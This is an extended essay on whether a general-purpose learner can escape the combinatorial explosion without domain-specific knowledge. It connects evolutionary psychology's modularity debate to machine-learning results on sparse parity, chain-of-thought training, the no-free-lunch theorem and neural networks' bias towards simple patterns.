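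In 2000 Fodor argued that the mind can't consist entirely of specialised mechanisms, because something has to send each problem to the mechanism that can deal with it. A mechanism for catching cheats, for example, should start work when two people are making a deal, but not when they are playing cards or sharing lunch. Whatever tells these situations apart has to handle all of them, so it can't itself be specialised.

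Barrett (2005), in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, answers with a comparison to enzymes. Each enzyme in a cell meets a great variety of molecules, without anything delivering them, and acts only on those that fit it. In the same way, perception could post its results in a shared workspace, and each specialised device could pick up whatever matched its template, with no need for a dispatcher.

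This shows that a mind can do without a central dispatcher, but the approach works best when a problem has an obvious identifying feature, as a face does. A deal can consist of a handshake, a signature or a favour returned a year later, and these share no shape that a template could match. Either perceptual processes must already have identified the deal, which takes considerable general understanding, or the cheat-catching device has to examine everything in the workspace to check for deals.

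The modules also need a way to combine their outputs, since people think about several subjects at once. Carruthers proposes that language does this by putting ideas from different modules into one sentence. The encyclopedia's entry, revised in July 2025, concludes that compelling general arguments for a modular mind are hard to find, though it does not treat either problem as ruling one out.

### Screwdrivers, eyes and crab shells

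In 1998 Lawrence Shapiro and William Epstein objected that one tool can do several jobs. The same screwdriver puts a screw in and takes it out, so people can solve a particular problem without having a special mechanism for it. Tooby and Cosmides (1998), in *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences*, accept this point but reply that the comparison leaves out the machinery that decides how to use the screwdriver, which must treat the two jobs differently. This is true, but the difference may be only one instruction about which way to turn, which a person who had never seen a screw could learn in a few seconds.

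Shapiro and Epstein also asked why natural selection would produce new parts when old ones could take on new work. For example, eyes that evolved for spotting predators can spot relatives as well. Wheeler and Atkinson think this doesn't address Tooby and Cosmides' argument, which was against mechanisms that could do many jobs from the start, such as the General Problem Solver. Reuse explains how a part comes to have many jobs, but it doesn't show that such a mechanism could have evolved.

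Tooby and Cosmides's reply is milder than their 1992 chapter. They agree that evolutionary reasoning can't settle the matter without experiments. They also expect the mind to mix general and specialised mechanisms, as the body does. The cells of very different organs produce energy in the same way, but carrying oxygen in the blood takes a specialised protein, haemoglobin. Most importantly, they had called the need for domain-specific content a logical inevitability in 1992, but now claim only that no general design "presently proposed" can solve certain problems that people solve routinely. They call earlier attempts to learn syntax with neural networks sharp failures. Their claim about the designs of 1998 is much easier to defend, but a later design could overturn it.

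Deciding whether a design is general is surprisingly hard. Wheeler and Atkinson define a domain as a problem that affected how well our ancestors reproduced, or a set of suitably related problems of this kind. This definition is hard to apply to a crab's shell, which protects it from predators that cut and from predators that crush. The shell is a fairly general solution if these are two problems, but a specialised one if both are part of the problem of not being eaten. Wheeler and Atkinson find no reason to prefer either description, and suspect that the same is true in many disputes about the mind.

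Pietraszewski and Wertz suggested in 2022 that the debate over modular minds rests on a confusion, with one side using "module" for anything that has a particular function and the other for anything cut off from the rest of the mind. Egeland replied in 2024 that people on both sides often mean something domain-specific, so there is a real disagreement. Egeland seems to be right, but whether a system counts as domain-specific still depends on how its job is described. A network that predicts the next word has one job on one description and thousands on another, since the text might be a recipe, a contract or a football report. It is more informative to ask how many other subjects the same starting structure would serve.

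### Yudkowsky's reversal

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Tooby and Cosmides are closer to the truth than the Standard Social Science Model but went slightly too far. He argues that, compared with chimpanzees, people learn vastly more tasks their ancestors never faced, such as algebra, driving and programming. Tooby and Cosmides' own premise of combinatorial explosion applies to these tasks as it does to possible actions, so natural selection could not have supplied a specialised part for each. Having more specialised parts therefore can't explain people's advantage over chimpanzees.

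Yudkowsky agrees that some parts of the brain are specialised by subject, but he thinks the important parts are components of thinking in general, such as memory and the ability to form categories. They are specialised in the way the heart is specialised for pumping blood, which is useful for running down prey and for almost everything else.

Tooby and Cosmides could reply that specialised parts can be combined. Twenty parts, each either in use or not, allow about a million combinations, so a small set of parts might cover many tasks. But then something has to pick a useful combination for a task that nobody has met before. Cosmides and Tooby's account of improvisation assigns that work to more general mechanisms, with support from specialised ones. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky is then mostly about whether the general or the specialised mechanisms do the harder part.

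Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, suggest that evolved motives set the goals and signal when they have been met, while general problem-solving finds the means, including new ones. A hungry child can cry, search the kitchen or copy her sister, and she has succeeded when the hunger ends. In their animal example, some ravens faced with meat hanging from a long string pull up a length with the beak, hold it down with a foot and pull again, though their ancestors had no such problem to solve.

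### Buckner and Long on artificial learners

Researchers can check what a neural network started with, but they have to infer what a human baby started with. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, Buckner (2023) therefore proposes testing the old dispute over innate knowledge by experiment. Researchers would build some systems with hand-programmed knowledge and others with only general means of learning, then see which perform better or behave more like people.

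Buckner expects general learning mechanisms to succeed, but he allows for many inborn ones. The psychologist Gary Marcus had described empiricists as people who assume no inborn knowledge and almost no inborn procedures, and leave the rest to experience. Buckner objects that this describes almost no one. Locke and Hume thought that the mind's first ideas came from the senses, but they assumed that faculties such as memory and imagination were inborn.

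Buckner calls his position moderate empiricism. It accepts mental faculties but rejects inborn ideas, so it allows a memory that can store anything but not a detector that responds only to flies and triggers a tongue strike. On this view, the mind's first concepts must come from general-purpose operations on sensory information, though operations suited to faces or tribes can develop later through learning. For AI, he recommends networks with several parts that play the roles of faculties such as attention, memory and imagination, which are close to the components Yudkowsky had in mind.

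Buckner and Marcus disagree about cases in between. Many image networks are built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. Marcus counts this assumption as inborn knowledge. Buckner accepts it as long as it also helps with non-spatial data, but he is more suspicious of adjusting a network's layers to suit one game. Others divide the cases differently, and Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt deny that any general learners exist.

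Nativists, who think much of the mind's structure is inborn, have not conceded. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, argue that the gap between what people experience and what they come to know is a reason to posit more innate structure. *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*, a 2023 paper on the history of the dispute, concludes that deep learning gives empiricists no strong encouragement.

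Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, likewise extends a dispute originally about human and animal minds to the building of artificial ones. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) groups Long with Buckner as crediting AI's recent success to empiricist design, and objects that this success bears on people only if machines learn as people do. That is a good objection to conclusions about babies, but it does less to defend Tooby and Cosmides, whose claim covers every possible learner. A single machine that learned a hard subject without domain-specific content would refute that claim, even if it worked nothing like a brain and people turned out to have hundreds of modules.

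Buckner's test does not consider where a learner's data comes from. A language model that started with only general faculties would pass it, but Tooby and Cosmides would object that relying on human writing merely shifts the problem from the learner to the text.

### Four questions for each case

To tell whether a trained network escapes the problem or only relocates it, we need to know what was in its starting structure, what the data supplied, who defined error, and what resources training used. The one-weight network that learned to continue 2, 4, 8 is small enough to show how these questions apply.

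The learner's starting structure was a formula that ruled out 14 in advance, so whoever chose the formula had already solved most of the problem. The formula isn't about any particular subject, but it is useless for a sequence that grows in any other way. In larger networks, the starting structure also includes any stored knowledge, as Samuels would insist, and any settings that engineers chose to suit the task.

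The data contained two examples, that 4 follows 2 and that 8 follows 4. These examples contain little besides the pattern, whereas people have already sorted some of the information in a labelled photograph or a paragraph of English.

A programmer defined error as the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer. This measure is as general as the formula, but someone still had to choose predicting the next number as the goal. Chiappe and MacDonald say that evolution set the goal for the hungry child. A machine's goal may come from an engineer, the rules of a game or people who grade the answers, and it may contain a lot of knowledge.

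It takes only eight steps to bring w within 0.01 of 2. For a harder problem, we would want to count the examples and computation needed and, above all, to know how fast both grow as the problem gets bigger, since a larger computer is little help against exponential growth.

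## Finding a hidden parity rule

In a favourite puzzle of machine learning theorists, we can calculate both how many examples and how much computation a learner needs. The input is a string of 100 random bits, each 0 or 1. Six positions matter, and the learner does not know which. The label is "odd" if those six contain an odd number of ones and "even" otherwise. The learner sees labelled strings and then has to label new ones. Theorists call this a sparse parity problem because the label depends on the parity (oddness or evenness) of only a few positions.

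There are 1,192,052,400 ways to choose six positions from 100. How much data a learner needs to single out the right hypothesis is a separate question from how long the learner takes to find it.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose a learner has a finite hypothesis space that contains the true rule, and it picks any hypothesis that fits all its examples. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It fits m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below e^(−εm). If the space has |H| hypotheses, the chance that any of the bad ones fits all m examples is therefore below |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance under δ, it is enough to have

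m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) credits this standard result to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. Suppose we want to be 99% sure of getting a rule that is right on at least 95% of strings (δ = 0.01, ε = 0.05). The natural logarithm of 1.19 billion is about 20.9 and that of 100 is about 4.6, so about 510 examples suffice. A space of 10¹²⁰ hypotheses, the number of action sequences Tooby and Cosmides calculated for a single hour, is 10¹¹¹ times larger but requires about 5,620 examples, only 11 times as many.

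Learning a parity rule takes even fewer examples than the formula suggests. Any wrong set of positions gives the wrong label on exactly half of all strings, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 37 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is below 1%.

A huge hypothesis space therefore doesn't necessarily need huge amounts of data, but it must leave out most conceivable rules. There are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) ways to label all the strings of 100 bits, and for a space containing every one of them, the number of examples required by the formula exceeds the number of strings. A learner using that space is in the same position as the one that gave equal weight to every continuation of 2, 4, 8. Restricting the space to parities is already a strong inductive bias. The formula also assumes the learner can find a hypothesis that fits the data, which may be the hard part.

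### Why a near miss looks like a failure

A program checking a billion sets a second could try every set of six positions in just over a second. With ten hidden positions it would need nearly five hours, and with twenty about 17,000 years, although 76 examples would still be enough to identify the set.

Gradient training usually avoids this kind of search by following the slope of the error, but a parity rule provides no slope to follow. Suppose that only positions 3 and 8 matter, and the guess is 3 and 5. The guess gives the right label whenever bits 5 and 8 are equal, which for random bits is half the time. Similarly, a guess with five of the six positions right scores 50%, the same as a guess with none right, so the score doesn't improve until all six are correct.

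A theorem extends this point to a large family of learners. In the statistical-query model, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced, a learner receives no individual examples. It chooses a quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on a string and its label, and receives the average of that quantity over all strings, accurate to within τ. Gradient training comes close to this model. Each step computes how the error would change with each weight, averaged over a batch of examples, and the limited size of the batch makes the average inexact.

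Different parity rules are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of any single quantity's correlations with them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² rules can therefore have a correlation above τ, and for the rest the answer may be uninformative. With τ = 0.01, one query can detect at most 10,000 of the 1.19 billion sets, so covering them all takes about 120,000 queries. Better accuracy reduces the number of queries, but an average accurate to 0.01 already takes roughly 10,000 examples. For parities of any size, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a learner needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially accurate answers.

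The theorem guarantees only that each algorithm will fail on some parity, not which one, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They prove that networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with small random disturbances, fail on every fixed parity above a certain size. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) adds that any kind of network flexible enough to represent all parities will have the same hard cases, though most of the other rules it can represent may be easy to learn. This supports Tooby and Cosmides's view that generality has a drawback, but only for the hardest rules in the class.

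### What networks manage without help

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested how close neural networks come to the theoretical limit. They used strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four hidden positions. They tried 15 network configurations, some with components designed to suit parity and others that were ordinary networks with one hidden layer. For every combination of network, string length and number of hidden positions, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps, using the best of four step sizes. A simplified transformer also succeeded, though it needed batches of at least 16 examples. On these small puzzles, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of the string length, with an exponent proportional to the number of hidden positions. This is close to the statistical-query limit.

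Most runs stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time and then improved abruptly. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that the networks were learning gradually during this period rather than guessing at random. The weights on the hidden positions grew steadily while accuracy stayed flat. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Making a network much wider also didn't speed it up in proportion, though it should have if each extra neuron were another guess.

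This is possible because an untrained network's output depends slightly on many combinations of bits, rather than on one guessed set of positions. This leaves a faint slope that differs between the hidden positions and the others. For one simple type of neuron, Barak and colleagues calculate that the difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2) for k hidden positions among n bits, and that detecting it over the noise in the data takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. That is about 27,000 examples for 30 bits and four hidden positions, and about ten billion for 100 bits and six.

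Networks have failed on larger puzzles. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, trained a small transformer on strings of 100 bits. Once there were four hidden positions, it could not learn the rule from ten million examples. Singhal and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on 100,000 strings with ten hidden positions. It labelled all the training strings correctly but only 50.7% of new ones, although about 50 examples contain enough information to identify the hidden positions.

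More resources help up to a point. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in which a learner can succeed through a large network, many examples, long training or luck. Wider networks were found to need fewer examples because some of their neurons were likely to start with useful weights. But going from six hidden positions to seven multiplies the number of possible sets by 13, and going from seven to eight multiplies it by nearly 12. If the computation needed grows at the same rate, a thousand times more computation is enough for only two more positions, so for parity Tooby and Cosmides are right that a bigger computer is a poor solution.

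### A learner that knows the rule is arithmetic

A different learner solves the 100-bit puzzle almost instantly. It assumes from the start that the label is the sum of some of the bits, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Each position has an unknown s, equal to 1 if its bit is in the sum and 0 if not, and each example gives one equation in these unknowns.

For example, suppose the three-bit string 110 has the label 1 (odd), 111 has the label 0 (even) and 011 has the label 1. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₂ + s₃ = 1. Adding the first two cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The third equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The hidden positions are the first and the third.

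This method is Gaussian elimination, which schoolchildren use on ordinary simultaneous equations. With 100 unknowns it needs 100 independent equations, and 110 random examples supply them more than 99.9% of the time. The calculation takes on the order of a million simple operations. The learner doesn't have to know that six positions matter. It picks the right set out of all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, about 10³⁰, a far larger hypothesis space than the one in which gradient training failed. So the size of the space doesn't determine how long the search takes either.

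Elimination adds individual examples together, whereas a gradient averages over them and loses the exact relations between them. Elimination also has to store earlier examples. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any parity learner with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples.

The method fails if some of the labels are wrong. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives a formula for how errors build up when a learner adds examples together. If 5% of labels are wrong, the label of a sum of 50 examples is correct only 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) calls finding an efficient method for noisy parities a long-standing open problem. Gradient training tolerates noise better. Barak and colleagues'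 networks found three hidden positions among 50 even when nearly half the labels were wrong.

Elimination uses no knowledge of faces or kin, and would work equally well on light switches or playing cards. But it is still domain-specific, because it works only on rules of one mathematical form and someone had to know that the puzzle had that form. The designer therefore solved the hardest part of the problem before the learner saw any examples.

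A designer can also build a good method into a network's starting weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient training from a suitably constructed network learns parities in a time that grows only as a power of the string's length. In principle, one starting network could learn anything that some program can learn within a fixed budget of time and examples. Such a network would be a content-free learner that escapes the argument in theory, but the obvious way to build it is to have it try out programs, shortest first, and the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Singhal and colleagues count about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters.

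They shorten this search with a pretrained language model. The model sees 100 labelled strings and proposes up to five programs, and they use a second set of 100 strings to choose which program to keep. On the puzzle with ten hidden positions, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking produced a program that was right on every test string when it could use software tools, but did no better than chance without them. The model had learned from a great deal of human writing, presumably including accounts of parity and elimination, so this too looks like a relocation. Even this knowledge did not help when the labels came from SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to scramble its input, where accuracy stayed at 50.1%.

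### Supplying the partial answers

Gradient training does much better when the data include written-out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. In Wen and colleagues' version, each string of bits comes with the parity of the first hidden position, then of the first two, and so on up to the final answer.

Each partial answer equals the one before it unless the next hidden bit is 1. To predict a partial answer, the network needs only the previous one and the bit at one of the 100 positions. It can learn each position's effect separately, because only the right position predicts when the partial answer changes. Six steps with 100 candidates each give 600 possibilities, compared with 1.19 billion possible sets of six positions.

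With these steps, Wen and colleagues' smallest transformer, which had a single layer, learned parities of 20 to 100 positions in strings of 100 bits. The number of examples it needed grew roughly linearly with the number of positions. Without the steps, ten million examples were not enough for the same network to learn a parity of four positions. Training repeatedly on the same data let most of their transformers solve, without steps, a smaller puzzle that had 20 bits and six hidden positions. This took up to 1,000 passes through 10,000 examples, whereas five passes were enough with steps.

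Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar contrast between training with and without intermediate steps. The steps combine the hidden bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. If training supplies the correct partial answers, one update of the weights is enough to learn the rule. In their experiments on 64-bit strings with 32 hidden positions, a network trained only on final answers learned nothing from 100,000 examples. A network that had to rely on its own partial answers also failed, because early mistakes spoiled the later steps. It succeeded when a filter blocked the later steps until the earlier ones were working.

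The network trained on partial answers also had a built-in function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so training only had to find which bits to pair. But the network trained on final answers had the same function and still failed, which suggests that the partial answers made the difference.

In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned from examples whose steps took the hidden positions in different orders, and the data and training time still grew about linearly with the number of positions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that training can supply the steps at first and then withdraw them in stages, leaving a transformer that gives the answer directly. The network could have represented the rule all along, so it needed the steps only to learn it.

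Worked examples may be enough to teach parity even when they are a minority of the training data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the parity of all the bits in a 50-bit string. A quarter of the examples showed the steps and the rest gave only the answer. After millions of examples, the network still gave short answers and scored 50%, because short answers were more common in the data. When the researchers sampled its answers at random in the proportions it had learned, it wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time, and those answers were right. They then switched to reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Answers with steps, which were already in the training data, earned the reward more often, so they became more common and accuracy quickly rose to 100%. In the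 simplified case the researchers analysed mathematically, their proof that this training works requires that worked examples are not exponentially rare.

In all these experiments, a program that already knew which positions mattered computed the partial answers, and the network learned from them. By Tooby and Cosmides's rule against shell games, the structure has been moved again, this time into the data. This is also a plausible model of one way human writing helps a language model. A person who writes out a long calculation line by line gives the model a series of small problems to learn instead of one very hard one.

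### Bits that are not quite random

The data can also make the parity rule easier to find, even if nobody knows the rule in advance. In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019), training failed completely when each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the network found a perfect solution when each bit had a 60% chance of being 1.

An example with two hidden positions shows why. The label is odd when the two bits differ. If the first bit is 1, the label is odd only when the second is 0, which has a probability of 40%. If the first bit is 0, the second must be 1, which has a probability of 60%. Each hidden bit therefore helps predict the label on its own, while the irrelevant bits don't. If each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, both probabilities would be 50%, and neither hidden bit alone would help.

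The clue weakens quickly as the number of hidden positions grows. With six, the two probabilities differ by only about 0.0003, so a learner would need either a huge sample or more lopsided bits. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) uses lopsided bits in the first stage of training to reveal the hidden positions. It then switches to evenly distributed bits so that the network learns the rule on ordinary strings. With this method, the computation needed grows only as a power of the string's length. A teacher arranged that order, but lopsided data can also occur without one. A network that learns from such data has a better claim to have escaped the combinatorial explosion than one that copies partial answers, because the clue comes from how often things happen in the world.

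Parity on uniformly random bits is an extreme case, because knowing only some of the bits the rule uses gives no information about the answer. Tooby and Cosmides's argument is strongest here, and unaided gradient training fails much as they would predict. But networks learn from photographs and sentences far more easily than they learn parity.

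## The preference of networks for simple patterns

Tooby and Cosmides wrote that a perfectly general problem-solver can know only what is true in every conceivable universe. The no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning seems to support them, because it proves that all learners perform equally well on average over every possible pattern in the data. But nearly all of those patterns look like noise, unlike photographs and sentences. A learner biased toward simple patterns might therefore be general enough for our universe without any built-in knowledge of photographs or sentences.

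### The no-free-lunch theorem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried five of the eight kinds and has to predict whether each of the other three is tasty. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label those three, and all of them fit the five it has tried.

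Whatever the learner predicts, one of the eight labellings agrees with all three predictions, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct predictions, half of the 24. A learner that has enjoyed five bowls therefore averages half whether it expects to enjoy the rest, expects them to be disgusting, or guesses by flipping a coin. The same counting argument works for any number of inputs. David Wolpert, who proved the general theorem in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

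This average gives every labelling equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that equal weights assume that learning is impossible, as with the learner that gave every continuation of 2, 4, 8 equal weight. Wolpert replied that people who think the world is more orderly must justify their belief. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has not justified the equal weights either. This seems right, but it leaves both sides without a proof.

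A weaker theorem holds without the equal weights. Any fixed rule that turns data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such learner therefore needs an inductive bias, and to that extent Tooby and Cosmides are correct. But the bias could be specific to a subject such as oatmeal, or as broad as an expectation that similar things will have similar labels.

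Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of hypotheses that the user has picked for the problem at hand. The algorithm itself can then be completely general. But if the user draws on knowledge of the subject to pick the hypotheses, that knowledge has only moved from the algorithm to the choice of hypotheses. To avoid relying on such knowledge, a learner would need one bias that works for many subjects without adjustment.

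### How simple real data are

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints it. A one-line program can print a million 1s. Most strings of a million digits have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than 1 in 500 binary strings of a given length have a program ten or more bits shorter than the string.

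No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, but the size of a compressed file plus the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used ordinary software to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB. When they shuffled the data first, the same method gave 836.7 MB and 9.69 GB. The original order therefore reduced the compressed size of the text by more than half, but that of the speech by only about 14%. If the text had been random, the chance of compressing it this far would have been less than 1 in 10¹²⁹²⁹¹³⁹⁸⁷. Both collections record human language, so these results are weak evidence about rainfall or leopards.

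A learner usually has to predict labels, and a network that predicts labels can also be used to compress them. If it gives every correct label a probability of 90%, a standard code needs only about 0.15 bits for each yes-or-no label instead of one. Ten thousand labels then take about 1,520 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the network. Goldblum and colleagues used this method to compress the labels of most of their tabular datasets and of two collections of photographs. They also proved that no network of limited size can predict a large enough set of random labels noticeably better than chance, because the labels have no pattern for it to represent.

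### Image networks on tables

Goldblum and colleagues then tested convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts. These networks detect the same small patterns all over a picture, which makes sense because neighbouring pixels in a picture are usually related. The researchers turned each column of a table into one pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection and the assumptions about pictures were no help. The networks still predicted the labels well.

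To explain this, the researchers used a formula that limits how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training examples. If K bits are enough to describe the trained network and it learned from n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With a 2,000-bit description and 100,000 examples, the gap is at most about 8 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The formula for parity rules depended on the number of hypotheses, but this one depends on the length of the chosen hypothesis, so it works even if the hypothesis space is infinite. This formula accounted for most of the networks' success on the tables.

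This is good evidence that a bias useful for pictures can also be useful elsewhere. But people had already solved much of the relevance problem before training began, by choosing columns such as the airline and the departure time and leaving out irrelevant details.

### Trained and untrained language models

Goldblum and colleagues also measured the probabilities that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences. They built the sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication, division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest such formula that produces it. The probabilities fell exponentially as complexity increased, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did.

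GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human writing, which is full of simple sequences. The researchers therefore generated strings of 0s and 1s from randomly initialized, untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model. They defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 000000 has complexity 1 and 010101 has complexity 2. Among ten-symbol strings, the untrained networks produced simple ones exponentially more often than complex ones. The networks also predicted the next symbol better than chance when the string was simple.

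For strings of 100 symbols, training lowered complexity far more than the networks' design did. Purely random strings had an average complexity of 98.36. Strings from untrained networks of three sizes averaged 98.00, 97.99 and 98.00, while strings from the trained versions averaged 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34. The drop of about 0.36 in the untrained networks looks tiny, but with 100,000 strings from each source, chance can't explain it.

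However, untrained networks may still produce the very simplest strings far more often than chance would, even if most of their output is noise. The average would fall by 0.36 if one string in 270 were a single symbol repeated 100 times and the rest were random, and chance produces such a string only about once in 10³⁰ tries. Most of the trained models' preference came from text written by people.

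### Weakening the preference

If a preference for simplicity lets networks learn, weakening it should make them learn worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using rules that assign a label to each of the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. The network saw the labels for 64 combinations and had to predict the rest. 2⁶⁴ rules, or about 18 billion billion, fit the labels it saw, and a learner that picks one of these at random scores 50% on average.

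The researchers varied the spread of the networks' initial random weights. With a narrow spread, the networks generalised well when the true rule was simple. With a spread eight times wider, they had a weaker preference for simple rules and did significantly worse on them. Both kinds of network failed on very complex rules, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

Mingard and colleagues explain why the preference has to be so strong. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of rules. In the narrow-spread networks, it also roughly halved the probability that random weights would produce any particular rule. The two effects cancelled, so these networks were about as likely to start with a simple rule as with a complex one. In the wide-spread networks, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average rule. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ rules,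 so the complex ones were together more probable than the simple ones, and training usually ended on a rule more complex than the true one.

The networks and the problem were small, but the experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the preference and performance changed with it. Although the spread of the initial weights is not specific to any subject, an engineer still has to choose a suitable spread.

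### Parts made of smaller parts

Many things consist of parts that consist of smaller parts, as a sentence contains phrases and phrases contain words. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial task with this structure, called the random hierarchy model. Each class, such as "portrait", has several alternative recipes, each a short series of parts. Each part in turn has several recipes made of smaller parts, and so on down to the symbols that the network sees. A random draw fixes the recipes in advance, and the network has to name the class from the symbols.

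Suppose there are eight classes, three levels, and eight recipes for everything, each with two parts. The bottom row then has eight symbols, and there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible rows. Networks with a single hidden layer had to be trained on a substantial share of all possible rows. Deep networks, which have many layers, needed roughly the number of classes times mᴸ examples, where m is the number of recipes and L the number of levels. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. A fourth level increases the number of possible rows to about 280 trillion, but the deep network needs only 32,768 examples.

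Deep networks manage this by learning which groups of symbols are interchangeable. If "ab" and "cd" encode the same part, the two pairs occur equally often in any given class. A network that learns these frequencies can treat both pairs as one symbol, which halves the length of the row. The next layers can then do the same with larger parts. When Cagnetta and colleagues swapped interchangeable pairs in the input, the output of a well-trained network's inner layers hardly changed. Networks developed this insensitivity at the same number of training examples as they needed to answer accurately.

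Deep networks can learn a nested pattern only if each small part gives at least a faint clue to the whole. The researchers also made a version of the task in which every small part occurred equally often in every class, so no part gave any clue. Parity is a special case of this version. Deep networks did little better than chance on it, even after seeing more than 90% of all possible rows. They also failed on the original task when the training method kept their inner layers from changing much.

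*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models…* (2026) describes the gap between deep and shallow networks as still a conjecture, though a well-supported one. It is harder to judge whether real data resemble the model. For a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 recipes, and calculated that a network should need about 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Modern networks do need about that many, but the range is wide and the researchers chose the assumptions themselves.

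If the model is roughly right, a deep network has a bias towards things made of parts, which sentences, faces and buildings all are.

### Rules that change at a touch

Recent work on transformers measures simplicity by low sensitivity. A rule's sensitivity on a string of bits is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The rule "are most of the bits 1?" has sensitivity 0 on 11110, because no single flip changes the answer, and sensitivity 3 on 11100, because flipping any of the three 1s changes it. For parity over the whole string, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the sensitivity equals the string's length.

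Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that when strings are long enough, a transformer with random weights will almost certainly have many strings of sensitivity 0, meaning that flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, because flipping any bit changes it, so the weight settings that compute parity take up a vanishing share of all settings. In experiments, the preference for insensitive rules persisted after training.

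Random transformers produce insensitive rules more often than they would if every rule were equally likely. Kövér and colleagues found that a rule chosen at random from all possible rules has at least one string of sensitivity 0 with a probability of about 0.63, compared with 1 for a random transformer. The gap is larger in the number of such strings, which averages one for a random rule but grows with string length for a sufficiently wide transformer.

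The proof is about very long strings, and its conclusion may not hold for ordinary ones. For example, it also covers the rule "repeat the first bit", which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths.

### Simple in which language?

Parity and "repeat the first bit" both have very short programs, yet according to the theorem a random transformer can't compute either. So transformers' preference can't be exactly for low Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers agree that networks favour simple rules but disagree about what makes a rule simple. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes another measure, based on how well an answer holds up when noise affects all the inputs at once.

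This is Goodman's "grue" objection again, since the length of a description depends on the language. Kolmogorov complexity provides a partial answer. A program can translate any general-purpose programming language into any other, so changing the language adds at most the length of the translator to a description. A translator of a few kilobytes hardly matters when the data is a gigabyte of text, but it could reverse every ranking when the data is only eight bowls of oatmeal.

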